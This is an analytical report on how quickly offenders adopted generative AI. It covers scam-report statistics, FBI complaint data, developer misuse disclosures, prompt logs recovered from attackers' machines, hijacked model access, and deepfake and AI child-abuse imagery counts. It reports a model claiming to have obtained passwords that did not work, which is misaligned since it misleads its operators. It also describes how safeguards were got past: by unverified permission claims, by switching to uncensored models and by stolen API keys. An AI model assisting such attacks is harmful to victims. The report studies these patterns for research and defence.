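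Chainabuse launched in May 2022 (TRM Labs, *TRM Announces Launch of Chainabuse, the Multi-Chain Scam Reporting Tool*), only six months before ChatGPT. It opened with hundreds of reports (RTTNews, *TRM Labs Partners Crypto Industry To Launch Scam Reporting Platform*), but the fitted line implies almost 49,000 between January 2021 and the site's launch. People must have added most of those later, either by importing them from elsewhere or by reporting old incidents. The projection past November 2022 therefore rests partly on backfilled records and partly on the first months of a new website, when reports would have grown as more people heard of it.

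An older site, BitcoinAbuse, provides a rough comparison. *Sorting Out the Bad Seeds* (Gomez, van Liebergen and colleagues, 2024) collected reports from the site and estimated what share of the total they made up. Its figures imply about 54,000 reports in 2021, 67,000 in 2022 and 14,000 in roughly the first five months of 2023. The weekly rate fell by about half after ChatGPT's release, while the rate on Chainabuse rose. Some people may have switched from BitcoinAbuse to Chainabuse. Such counts are also unstable. BitcoinAbuse received 102,721 reports in 2020, nearly twice as many as in 2021.

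In early June 2023, BitcoinAbuse began redirecting visitors to Chainabuse. The redirect came too late to cause the initial jump, but it could explain the later growth. TRM Labs (2023) announced on 11 October, the day after the study's data ended, that it had bought BitcoinAbuse and combined all the earlier reports into one platform. If Luu and Samuel collected their data after the merger, the series may also include some of those reports.

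An immediate jump also fits poorly with how slowly offenders seem to have adopted AI. Lin and colleagues found no criminal chatbot for sale until April 2023, and Sundriyal and colleagues found that the operational communities on Dread were still largely untouched by AI in January 2026. For AI to have caused the rise on AbuseIPDB, offenders would have had to use it to increase the number of attacking addresses by about a quarter within weeks. Much of what servers report automatically is scanning and password guessing, which simple scripts did long before ChatGPT.

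This objection is not decisive, because a rise spread over the first month or two would also show up as a jump. β₂ describes where the later line starts, not what happened in a single week. Offenders can also adopt a finished product quickly, as forum members did with Claude in 2026. However, a rapid effect on the wording of scams would be more plausible than one on the number of attacking addresses.

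### Controls and later releases

A control series would help most, meaning a count that has the same seasonal patterns and reporting habits as the main series but that the new model should not affect. If scam reports rose by 30% after a release and the control rose by 25%, the model could account for only about five percentage points of the rise. Luu and Samuel mention that a control series would strengthen the method, but they did not use one.

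A good first step for AbuseIPDB would be to count only reports from systems connected throughout the period. Crude password guessing could then serve as a control for phishing, where a language model is much more useful. In cryptocurrency, thefts that exploit software flaws could serve as a control for romance and investment scams, which depend on persuasive conversation. The data on both kinds of loss would have to come from the same reporting site, or a change at one site could again look like a change in crime.

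The choice of date also needs testing. Luu and Samuel treat ChatGPT as the first commercial generative model, but OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 for about two years when ChatGPT came out. An analyst can run the same regression on dozens of dates when nothing relevant happened. If many of them show a jump as large as the one in November 2022, the November jump is ordinary variation.

Later releases offer a further test because they did not coincide with the collapse of FTX. DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, would be a useful case because criminals began trying to jailbreak it so soon afterward. If the kinds of fraud that models help with rose similarly after several releases, while the controls did not, that would be much stronger evidence than a single jump. The test becomes harder as releases come closer together, because there is less undisturbed time to establish a trend.

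### Official counts of AI-related fraud

Police figures avoid some of the problems of volunteer websites. The largest set comes from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects complaints from the public. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 1,008,597 complaints and $20.9 billion in losses for 2025. A rough version of the same method fits a line to the annual losses for 2020 to 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much effect, and projects it forward.

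| Year | Reported losses | Projection from 2020–22 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | $13.2 billion |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | $16.3 billion |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | $19.3 billion |

Losses stayed close to their earlier trend, with a modest excess in 2025. That trend is based on only three points, two of them from the pandemic, which is far too few to be dependable, so this comparison cannot rule out a sizeable effect of AI. Fraud losses were already growing fast before ChatGPT's release. They rose by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, compared with 21% to 33% a year since.

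The figures for particular crimes are no easier to interpret. A fluent text generator most obviously helps with phishing, yet phishing and spoofing complaints to the FBI fell from 298,878 in 2023 to 191,561 in 2025, while losses rose from $18.7 million to $215.8 million. Among people over 60, phishing complaints rose from 2,856 to 48,064 while the overall number was falling. A change in how people file complaints or how the FBI sorts them seems more likely than a real 17-fold increase. Romance-fraud complaints barely changed between 2023 and 2024, then rose by 29% in 2025.

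The FBI also counted 22,364 complaints related to AI for 2025, or 2.2% of all complaints. Losses came to $893 million, or 4.3% of all losses, including $632 million from investment fraud. Businesses lost $30 million to AI-related email fraud, in which someone poses as an executive or supplier, and victims of romance fraud lost $19 million. The breakdown by type of crime covers only 13,496 of the complaints.

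These numbers don't measure how much fraud AI caused. The label applies to any complaint that mentions AI, so it can include someone who lost money on a worthless "AI trading" scheme run entirely by people. It also misses victims who never realised they were talking to a machine, which the FBI thinks is common in investment fraud. Even when an offender did use AI, the complaint cannot show whether the fraud would have failed without it.

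The figures can't show a trend in AI-related complaints because the category is new. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) notes that this report is the first in the nearly 25 years of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center to include a section on AI. In the tables for people over 60, the FBI marks AI-related complaints as not captured in 2023 and 2024. Without earlier counts, nobody can tell whether 22,364 complaints is a rise or a fall.

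A second year of data will only partly solve this. For example, 50,000 frauds reported to the FBI in each of two years might involve AI. If 20% of the victims mention it in the first year and 40% do in the second, after more press coverage and with a more familiar reporting form, the recorded number doubles from 10,000 to 20,000 although the amount of AI fraud has not changed.

Changes in the share of victims who report can also change the overall totals. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026), an Associated Press article from September, gives a record $15.9 billion in reported scam losses and cites estimates that the true total is more than $500 billion a year. If both figures cover the same crimes, victims report about 3% of what they lose. If they reported 4%, the official total would rise by about a third even with no increase in fraud.

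Analysts could partly correct the record by applying the same definitions to old and new complaints. Gomez and colleagues used a language model to sort cryptocurrency reports by what victims had written, because victims often picked the wrong category from the website's list. On previously unseen reports, 92% of the labels it assigned were correct, and it found 87% of the cases it should have. The FBI could sort its complaints from 2020 onwards in the same way to get consistent counts of crimes such as romance scams or cloned-voice calls before and after each release. These counts would still miss any use of AI that victims did not notice.

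## What company logs and incident reports show

People who report fraud to the police rarely know whether the offender used AI. The company that runs the model can find out more easily, because it can examine each account's prompts and the model's replies. OpenAI has published cases from such records since 2024, and Anthropic, Google and Microsoft publish similar reports.

### What developers and investigators can see

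A developer's logs cover offenders who never post on a forum, including spies and gangs with their own programmers. The logs record when the misuse happened, which requests the model refused and what went wrong. Sometimes the developer notices the misuse before there is a victim. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers accounts the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026, explains that Anthropic often sees propaganda campaigns while people are still building them. Social media companies usually see them only once the posts are circulating.

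A developer cannot see what happens to material after it leaves the model. In October 2026, OpenAI banned accounts behind a Russian influence operation in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to make campaign content.

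Incident responders work from the victim's computers or the attacker's servers, so they can establish what the attacker stole but often have to guess whether a model helped. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a criminal exploit for a previously unknown flaw that let attackers bypass two-factor authentication. Google had high confidence that a model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit, because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, both of which the attacker could have deleted.

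Neither group sees much of what offenders do with open-weight models on their own computers. Antipov's *Хакеры массово бойкотируют ChatGPT, Claude и Gemini* (2026) summarises a June report by the security company ReliaQuest, which found criminals moving to models such as Qwen, Dolphin and Mistral because the leading hosted models kept interrupting their attacks. If many offenders do this, a developer's logs could show misuse falling when it has only moved to other models. Offenders also divide their work among several models, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out, so each company may see only part of it.

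Nobody knows how many malicious accounts companies fail to detect, and companies choose which of the detected cases to publish. Anthropic describes the cases in its September 2026 report as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical misuse. Such reports are good evidence that a type of misuse has occurred, but not of how often it occurs.

### The best-documented cases

The table lists the best-documented cases from 2025 and 2026. The release date is unknown where the developer did not name the model version.

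| Actor | Model or product | Released | First known misuse | Disclosed | What the model did | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT28, a Russian state group | Qwen2.5-Coder (open-weight) | November 2024 | June 2025 | July 2025 | Wrote commands for malware to run on victims' computers | Built and delivered the malware |
| Criminal extorting 17 organisations | Claude Code | February 2025 | July 2025 | August 2025 | Broke into networks, chose data to steal, set ransoms | Directed the campaign |
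| GTG-1002, a Chinese state-sponsored group | Claude Code | February 2025 | September 2025 | November 2025 | Found weaknesses, broke in, collected passwords | Chose targets, directed the final copying of data |
| Criminals planning mass break-ins | Unknown, probably not Gemini | Unknown | By May 2026 | May 2026 | Helped find a flaw and write the exploit | Planned the campaign |
| Russian state-linked spies | Claude | Unknown | By August 2026 | July 2026 in part, then September | Ran phishing, rebuilt detected malware, sorted stolen email | Chose targets, adjusted the automated steps |
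| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft group | Claude | Unknown | By August 2026 | September 2026 | Searched for exposed keys, extracted data | Set goals, demanded payment |
| Chinese-speaking group in Changsha | Claude | Unknown | By August 2026 | September 2026 | Hunted for software flaws around the clock | Built the system, reviewed results |
| French-speaking hacktivist | Claude | Unknown | Spring 2026 | September 2026 | Wrote an exploit, ran searches, built a site exposing personal data | Chose political targets |
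| Russian influence operation | ChatGPT | Unknown | By May 2026 | October 2026 | Mostly wrote internal reports | Ran a false think tank |

In July, Microsoft made a partial disclosure, describing how attackers had tampered with hotel Wi-Fi systems to send malware to guests. Anthropic later attributed this method to Russian spies in its report.

In the extortion case from Anthropic's August 2025 report, one criminal used Claude Code against 17 organisations within about a month. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) quotes the company as saying that Claude analysed the victims' stolen financial records to work out how much to demand, and produced alarming ransom notes that appeared on their screens.

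The Chinese group went further by connecting Claude Code to ordinary open-source hacking tools. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes how the agent exploited a flaw in a public web server, collected keys inside the victim's network and used them to reach other systems, adapting when something unexpected happened. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations but got into only a handful, and its operators had to check Claude's work because it sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

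APT28's malware is unusual because it names the AI model it uses. While running on the victim's computer, it sends requests to Qwen2.5-Coder and carries out the commands that come back. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) treated malware of this kind as a new phase, in which attackers use AI during live operations and not only to prepare them faster.

Five of the cases have dates good enough to estimate at least one lag.

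| Case | Operational lag | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|
| APT28 | 7 months | 1 month |
| Extortion | 5 months | 1 to 2 months |
| Chinese espionage | 7 months | 2 months |
| Hacktivist | Unknown | About 4 to 6 months |
| Russian influence operation | Unknown | About 5 months |

The two lags for Claude Code start from its preview in February 2025. Anthropic made it generally available in May, the same day it released the more capable Claude 4 models. Counting from May shortens the lags to about two months for the extortion and four for the espionage. That may be the fairer measure if the attacks depended on the better models.

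Earlier misuse may have gone unnoticed, so the true operational lags could be shorter than these and the detection lags longer. Companies also pick striking cases to publish, so slow adopters are unlikely to appear. Even so, three capable groups put new products to serious use within two to seven months, which supports the assumption that capable offenders adopt new products quickly.

### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

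Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those with enough detail to classify. They gave each account a risk score out of 100, with up to 35 points for the person's intent, skill and evasion, up to 35 for how much the model could help, and up to 30 for actual or potential harm. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second.

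The researchers acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. It would have had to improve a great deal to explain the whole rise. The ratio of higher-risk to low-risk accounts grew by a factor of

(0.561 / 0.439) ÷ (0.335 / 0.665) ≈ 2.5.

If offenders' behaviour had not changed, Anthropic would have had to become two and a half times better at catching higher-risk accounts, relative to low-risk ones. That is possible for a company that adjusts its detection after every case, but a change in behaviour probably explains part of the increase.

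Most of these 832 people used Claude to prepare attacks, with 69% using it to develop tools, mainly malware. Only 54 used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832.

Technical skill was a weak predictor of risk. Its correlation with the rest of the score was 0.28, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation. Guru and colleagues conclude that the offenders who gain most from AI are not necessarily the more sophisticated ones. However, the score reflects what people tried to do and the harm that might follow, not whether their attacks worked. The sample also includes only people who had done enough to get banned, so a beginner who asked a few confused questions and gave up would not appear in it.

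### Prompt logs from attackers' machines

In August 2026, Cisco Talos, the threat-research group of the network company Cisco, examined records from offenders' own machines. Coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini save a history of requests on the user's machine, and some offenders had accidentally exposed these files online. Talos collected them, along with the instructions, programs and stolen data stored with them. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the offenders mostly used closed models and had every level of skill.

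Talos describes individual cases but gives no total for its collection. Some of the records are very long. One operator left 64 sessions, and another left two in which the assistant carried out more than 4,200 actions in total. The table shows six of the cases.

| Operator | Task | Skill, as Talos judged it | Refusals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder of a denial-of-service tool | Attacking websites through hijacked Android TVs | Little understanding of programming | Began after the model had built the basic tool | Apparent control of nearly 2,000 TVs, constant faults |
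| Bulk mailer | Testing millions of old email addresses | Experienced with email, weaker at software | Objected, then accepted an unverified claim | A working platform full of errors |
| French-speaking thief | Taking passwords and keys from vulnerable websites | Intermediate operator, novice-to-intermediate programmer | Unknown, as no conversation survived | Data from 54 targets |
| Spanish-speaking thief | Attacking small apps inside Telegram | Not rated | Refused, so the thief changed models | A database of more than 1,300 users |
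| Portuguese-speaking security tester | Probing shops and health sites, perhaps partly with permission | Junior to intermediate | Inconsistent | About 1.9 million password guesses in one attack, none correct |
| Chinese-speaking operator | Watching camera streams without an account | Not rated | Not described | Recordings found, but an attempt to take over a server failed |

The bulk mailer's case shows how much work people now hand over to models. He often typed little more than an order to do everything, and the model inspected the server, chose a method and wrote the code. The model also caused many of the faults it later spent hours fixing. Gmail began limiting the mail because the messages lacked valid signatures.

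Talos found that safeguards gave little protection. Offenders rarely needed clever tricks, and often only had to claim, without evidence, that they had permission. In the Android TV case, the model objected repeatedly, but only after the tool existed. The Spanish-speaking thief spent a long time arguing with a model that refused, then switched to an uncensored one that did the work quickly.

This seems to contradict ReliaQuest's finding that safeguards on the leading models disrupt attacks. Part of the difference may come from how Talos obtained its evidence. People who give up after repeated refusals leave much shorter logs than those who succeed, whose logs also come with tools and stolen data. The collection also covers only offenders careless enough to expose their files. Both findings fit what Hughes and colleagues saw on forums, where safeguards slowed determined offenders more than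 they stopped them.

Talos found that skill matters more than Anthropic's risk scores suggest. Novices could produce malicious programs that technically worked, but they could not improve them or explain what was wrong. Experts built far more, including Hephaestus, a system that divides an attack among more than a dozen specialised agents. It ran for several months and compromised organisations mainly in Southeast Asia, with hardly any refusals. Talos has better evidence on whether skill matters for success because it could see the outcome of each project.

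### Stolen accounts and hijacked models

A ban has little effect on an offender who can quickly get another account. Google found Chinese state-linked groups experimenting with software that registers accounts automatically and with services that pool many accounts behind one connection. Other offenders steal access from companies that build on a hosted model. These companies' programs identify themselves by sending an API key, a long password, with each request, and companies often leave these keys in public code or mobile apps by mistake.

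Someone who steals an API key can use computing power at the owner's expense or resell the key. The key also hides the thief, because the requests appear to the developer to come from a legitimate customer. Anthropic reports that the French-speaking hacktivist worked for a month entirely on stolen keys, mixing requests with those of the real owners. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

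Resellers now sell such access, and buyers risk being cheated, as they did with criminal chatbots. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap access to "Claude" but secretly served a different model. It also stole its customers' login details to sell to other resellers.

Another Russian-speaking criminal, who had earlier broken into hotel-booking companies, tricked an AI company's automated testing system into handing over the keys it held, then used similar methods against about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The criminal was trying to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, through suppliers and testers who might have access to it. Every attempt to reach the model failed.

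Automated agents can also steal access to AI models. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an agent that the security company Symantec caught with a decoy server set up to look like an unprotected AI model. The agent looks for models that anyone on the internet can reach and uses them to plan and direct further attacks. Its operators took the decoy for a real model and sent it their full instructions, which were to scan for targets, steal databases and passwords, and install software that mines cryptocurrency, for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person. The request described about 74 tools the model could use.

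The decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most came from people or programs searching for models, trying stolen keys or looking for exposed settings files. These requests show that the search for free access is widespread, but not how well the agent works, because the decoy recorded only the agent's instructions. Symantec captured those instructions in the summer, and the public learned of them in October, about two to four months later.

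Hijacking weakens the distinction between hosted and open-weight models, because many of the exposed models run on servers that companies set up for their own use, where no developer monitors requests or bans users. For a restricted model, theft could reduce the access lag to almost nothing, since a key stolen from any vetted organisation gives the thief access to whatever models that organisation may use. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models up to August 2026, but it would have missed any thief whose use looked enough like the key owner's.

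### States, organised groups and novices

State groups were experimenting with AI models within 15 months of ChatGPT's release. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had closed accounts belonging to five groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, which had mostly used the models for research, translation and fixing code. By 2025, state groups and an ordinary criminal were using new products in their operations after similar delays, as the table of lags shows. The extortionist used Claude Code about two months before Anthropic caught the Chinese spies doing so, but one case of each is too few to show that criminals are faster.

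Organised fraudsters have generally added AI to their existing methods. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found offenders doing this, including a scam network apparently based in Cambodia that wanted to work more efficiently and make fewer errors. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that the company banned another Cambodian operation in August 2026 that ran romance fraud, fake investments and police impersonation. Such a business can adopt a chatbot quickly because it already has staff, scripts and ways of collecting money.

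The groups differ more clearly in how fast they work once they have adopted a model. In one attack, suspected ShinyHunters affiliates went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. The Russian spies put effort into staying hidden, using AI agents to check whether security products had detected the group's malware and to rebuild it until none did. This is the trade-off between speed and secrecy that Morselli, Giguère and Petit described in 2007, except that secrecy takes less work with automation. Anthropic provides no comparable times from before AI, so the three-hour figure can't be used to measure how much faster the criminals have become.

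Because the tools accept plain-language instructions, novices can start as soon as anyone, but they tend to stall. The owner of the Android TVs had a working tool but could not keep it running. Several other beginners in the Talos logs used a model to search for software flaws and draft reports to companies that pay for such discoveries. Talos expects most of these reports to be worth little.

Some accounts describe a much larger change. CyberScoop summarised Anthropic's September report as showing that AI had removed the skill advantage of state hackers over lone criminals, and *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) covers a similar warning. The cases partly support this. The hacktivist, apparently working alone, gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets and built a search engine for tens of millions of stolen records.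 But Anthropic does not establish what this person could do beforehand. Two members of the Changsha group were computing students, one of whom had interned at a security company. There is good evidence that AI lets one competent person do the work of a team, but still little evidence that it does the same for an incompetent one.

In 2019, OpenAI expected staged release to affect mainly people with low or moderate skills. The developers' reports suggest that skilled offenders are among the first to do serious damage with a new product. These offenders may also be the hardest to delay, because they can steal access keys, pool accounts and run open-weight models.

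### Whether vendors gain from alarm

Almost everyone who publishes this evidence has something to sell, as SlashNext did when it publicised WormGPT. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (November 2026) presents the company's latest threat findings alongside its own AI defence product. WDBO noted that Anthropic was planning to go public when it issued its September report. A report that spies chose a developer's model may also advertise that model.

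Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, responded to the 2025 espionage case by accusing Anthropic of scaring people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Meta, which published open-weight models, also had an interest in how they were regulated. Some security specialists complained that Anthropic had left out technical details, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that would have let outsiders check its account.

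That complaint was fair in 2025 but is weaker now. Anthropic's September 2026 report lists addresses, domains and malware names, and outsiders have confirmed parts of it. Microsoft has described the same hotel Wi-Fi attacks. The investigators of All Eyes on Wagner gave Anthropic the original tip about an influence operation in the Central African Republic and independently confirmed who was involved. The Talos logs came from the attackers' own machines, so they did not depend on any developer's account, although Cisco also has security products to sell.

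The reports also include many findings that would not help the companies advertise their models, such as failures of their own safeguards. Anthropic found that most of the propaganda it detected drew little or no real audience, and that the hacking cases relied on familiar methods such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices. In Matthews (2026), *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, similarly said of the November findings that attackers mostly still target known flaws that nobody has fixed, but much faster and on a larger scale. Google did not disclose how many organisations one of the autonomous systems had successfully attacked.

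Commercial interest is more likely to affect which attacks a company publishes and how it describes them than to make it invent one. Specific claims, such as the number of victims or the hours between break-in and theft, are more reliable than statements that AI has transformed crime. The weakest claims are about how much difference the model made. Anthropic says that several campaigns would previously have needed teams of skilled people, but this is its investigators' judgement. No one can observe what the same offenders would have done without Claude, and Anthropic has not published a comparison with similar groups without access to it.

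## How fast image models were abused

People usually abused new image tools within days of release, while capable hackers took two to seven months to put new AI products to serious use. The image abuse consists mostly of sexual deepfakes and sexual imagery of children, whether real or invented. A sexual deepfake is a realistic fake image or video of an identifiable person, nearly always a woman who has not consented.

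### From release to abuse

The word "deepfake" comes from the username of someone who used free machine-learning software to put famous actresses' faces into pornographic videos, which he posted on Reddit in late 2017. The technology site Motherboard reported on the videos that December. In January 2018, after the abuse had begun, another user released FakeApp, which let people swap faces without being able to code. The lag between release and abuse is about two years if counted from November 2015, when Google released the best-known of the free software libraries.

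DeepNude, an app released in June 2019, turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude. It had no other purpose, so its operational lag was zero. The full version cost $50. Its developer withdrew it within days, after Motherboard publicised it, but copies kept circulating. A similar program ran on the messaging service Telegram. By the end of July 2020, the security company Sensity had counted more than 100,000 women whose fake nudes, made with that program, were publicly available.

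Unlike these single-purpose tools, Stable Diffusion could produce almost any image from a written description. Stability AI released it with open weights on 22 August 2022. Two days later, TechCrunch reported that users of the message board 4chan, where the model had leaked early, were already sharing fake nudes of celebrities. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) calls the arrival of open image models a step change, because people without technical expertise could now misuse them too.

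Evidence of AI-generated sexual images of children came later. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British non-profit that finds child sexual abuse material online and gets it removed, first saw AI-generated examples in spring 2023, seven to nine months after Stable Diffusion's release, according to its report *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023). Offenders had probably started earlier. *Generative ML and CSAM* (Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, 2023), a joint study by the Stanford Internet Observatory and the child-protection organisation Thorn, drew on Thorn's sampling of communities that share abuse images. It found that photorealistic computer-made images were less than 1% of the files there in mid-2023, but that their share had been growing since August 2022, the month Stable Diffusion was released.

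| Tool | Released | First documented abuse | Lag | Who documented it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face-swapping software | January 2018 (FakeApp) | Late 2017 | None | Motherboard |
| DeepNude | June 2019 | On release | None | Motherboard |
| Stable Diffusion, fake nudes of celebrities | August 2022 | August 2022 | 2 days at most | TechCrunch |
| Stable Diffusion, sexual images of children | August 2022 | Spring 2023 | 7 to 9 months at most | Internet Watch Foundation |
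| Grok's photo-editing feature | December 2025 | December 2025 | Days | Center for Countering Digital Hate, New York Times |

The seven to nine months include both the operational lag and the detection lag, because the foundation's analysts could only date the material they found, and most of it circulates where outsiders rarely see it.

### Counting images of children

For its 2023 report, the Internet Watch Foundation found that people had posted 20,254 AI-generated images to one dark-web forum that September. Twelve analysts assessed the 11,108 that looked most likely to be criminal and found that 2,978 broke British law. They judged 2,562 of those realistic enough to treat like photographs. The foundation acknowledged that a few prolific members had posted large batches and that a single forum may not be typical. In its ordinary work, by contrast, it took action against only 15 websites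 over AI-generated images between May and October 2023.

The later counts use different methods, so they do not form a single series.

| Period | What the foundation counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Criminal AI images on one forum | 2,978 |
| Spring 2024 | New criminal AI images on the same forum in a month | More than 3,500 |
| 2024 | AI images and videos found in all its work | About 7,000, including 13 videos |
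| 2025 | AI images and videos found in all its work | 8,029, including 3,443 videos |
| January to June 2026 | AI still images only | 6,310, against 4,512 in all of 2025 |

The figures for 2025 come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF)'s *Harm without limits* (2026). The 2024 total follows from the 14% annual increase reported in the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). In October 2026, the IWF's *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found* (2026) reported that the total for the first half of the year had already passed the total for 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives both numbers, and InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026) notes that they exclude video.

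The foundation found fewer still images in 2025 than in 2024, despite the headline increases. If it found about 7,000 items in 2024 and only 13 were videos, nearly all were still images. In 2025 it found about 4,500 still images, roughly a third fewer, and then 6,310 in the next six months. Offenders' output probably did not change that much. They tend to post AI images in large batches, so a few discoveries can change a year's total, and analysts find more when they spend more time looking.

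The growth in video is much harder to attribute to chance. The foundation counted 3,443 AI videos in a year, up from 13. That is a large number, although the percentage increase of 26,385% is not very informative because the starting count was so low. Its analysts first documented fully synthetic videos in a July 2024 report, when the movement was jerky and the fakes were obvious. Realistic ones were common in 2025. The analysts placed 65% of the AI videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos.

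These counts are also likely to miss a growing share of the material. Analysts label an image as AI-generated only if its source or hidden data indicates this, so the most convincing fakes may be counted as photographs. The foundation also cannot see what people exchange in encrypted chats or keep on their own computers. Many offenders began using AI early, but AI-generated material was still a fairly small part of everything the foundation found in 2025.

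CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) records that in the first half of 2026 British children reported 420 cases of sexual images they believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of those images may have been made with ordinary editing software. A study of 11 countries by UNICEF, the child-protection network ECPAT and Interpol, which the Internet Watch Foundation cites, estimated that at least 1.2 million children had their images turned into sexual deepfakes within a year. Analysts who search public websites will never see most of these deepfakes.

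### Models built to depict real people

Anyone with the weights of an image model can train it a little further so that it reliably depicts a particular person, then share the adapted version. To measure how common this had become, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, collected the public descriptions of every model tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a website for sharing image models. They found 34,439 models, which had been downloaded 14.9 million times in total. For ethical reasons, they did not generate any images themselves.

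The first of these models appeared in November 2022, three months after Stable Diffusion's release. Civitai opened that same month, so earlier ones may have circulated elsewhere. Users uploaded almost 2,400 in December 2024. The researchers also reviewed 15,349 versions of two popular model families on Civitai and the larger site Hugging Face, and labelled by hand those meant to depict a real person. About 96% of the people depicted were women. Some were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

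Uploads jumped in August 2024, the month Black Forest Labs released Flux, a better open-weight model. A jump in a single month could have other causes, as with the rise in scam reports after ChatGPT's release, but the hand-labelled sample supports the link to Flux. Real people were the subject of 29% of the Flux versions and 7% of the Stable Diffusion ones. By December 2024 the share had reached 44% among Flux versions of the most common type on Civitai. An existing community seems to have adopted the better model within weeks.

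The study measures the supply of tools more directly than harm. A download may lead to no images or to thousands, and one person may download many models. Pictures of actresses are also not always sexual. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models carried the tag "sexy" and 0.2% the tag "nude", but Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to omit those tags.

### Grok's eleven days

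Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. According to Newswav, X introduced a feature on 29 December 2025 that let users alter real photographs. People immediately began asking Grok to undress women in pictures that others had posted, and Grok posted the results publicly. X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on 14 January.

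Two organisations estimated the scale. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis, put the number of sexualised images of women at 1.8 million or more. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok had made over 11 days and sorted them with the help of AI. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the main result, which is that 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, were sexualised. Scaled up, that comes to

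0.65 × 4.6 million ≈ 3.0 million.

With a sample this large, chance could shift the total by only about 30,000 in either direction. The figure for children is less precise. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports an estimate of 23,000, which corresponds to about 100 images in the sample. Chance alone gives that estimate a 95% range of roughly 18,000 to 28,000, and any images the software misjudged would add to the uncertainty.

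The two estimates agree reasonably well. The New York Times figure works out to about 200,000 images of women a day over nine days. Newswav reports that almost two million of the centre's total showed women, or about 180,000 a day. Both estimates depend on what counts as sexualised. The term included people in swimwear as well as more explicit images, so three million is not a count of crimes or of images made from photographs of real people.

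The abuse was also detected unusually quickly. Grok posted its images in public, so journalists were reporting on them within days, and both estimates came out on 22 January, 24 days after the feature appeared.

### Why image abuse came faster

In the trials with novices, models helped most when their output was the finished product. An image is a finished product, and anyone can see whether it has worked and easily try again if it hasn't. Someone who asks a chatbot for malware often cannot tell why the code fails, and a failed attempt may alert the victim.

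Abusing image models takes so little skill that many offenders have been teenagers, few of whom could have used the AI models of 2023 and 2024 to break into a company's network. The Internet Watch Foundation describes a 2023 case in Spain in which 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims of "undressing" apps and investigators identified 11 boys who had made or shared the images. In South Korea in 2024, fake sexual images spread through the military and more than 200 schools and universities, and over 80% of the people arrested were teenagers.

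The image itself also does all or most of the harm. A fake nude humiliates the person it depicts even if everybody knows it is fake and she makes no mistake, whereas a fraudster's message works only if the recipient believes it and sends money. Spam filters and banks can stop some fraud, but no comparable defender can prevent the harm from a fake nude.

Most of these offenders don't want money, so they don't face the problem of collecting payment, which held back ransomware for more than twenty years. Some sell images or access to tools, and a few use images for blackmail, but the typical user wants the picture itself or wants to hurt someone he knows. Anderson, Clayton and colleagues describe the growth of a new cybercrime in six steps, and two of the slowest, finding a way to scale up and getting the proceeds out, hardly apply here.

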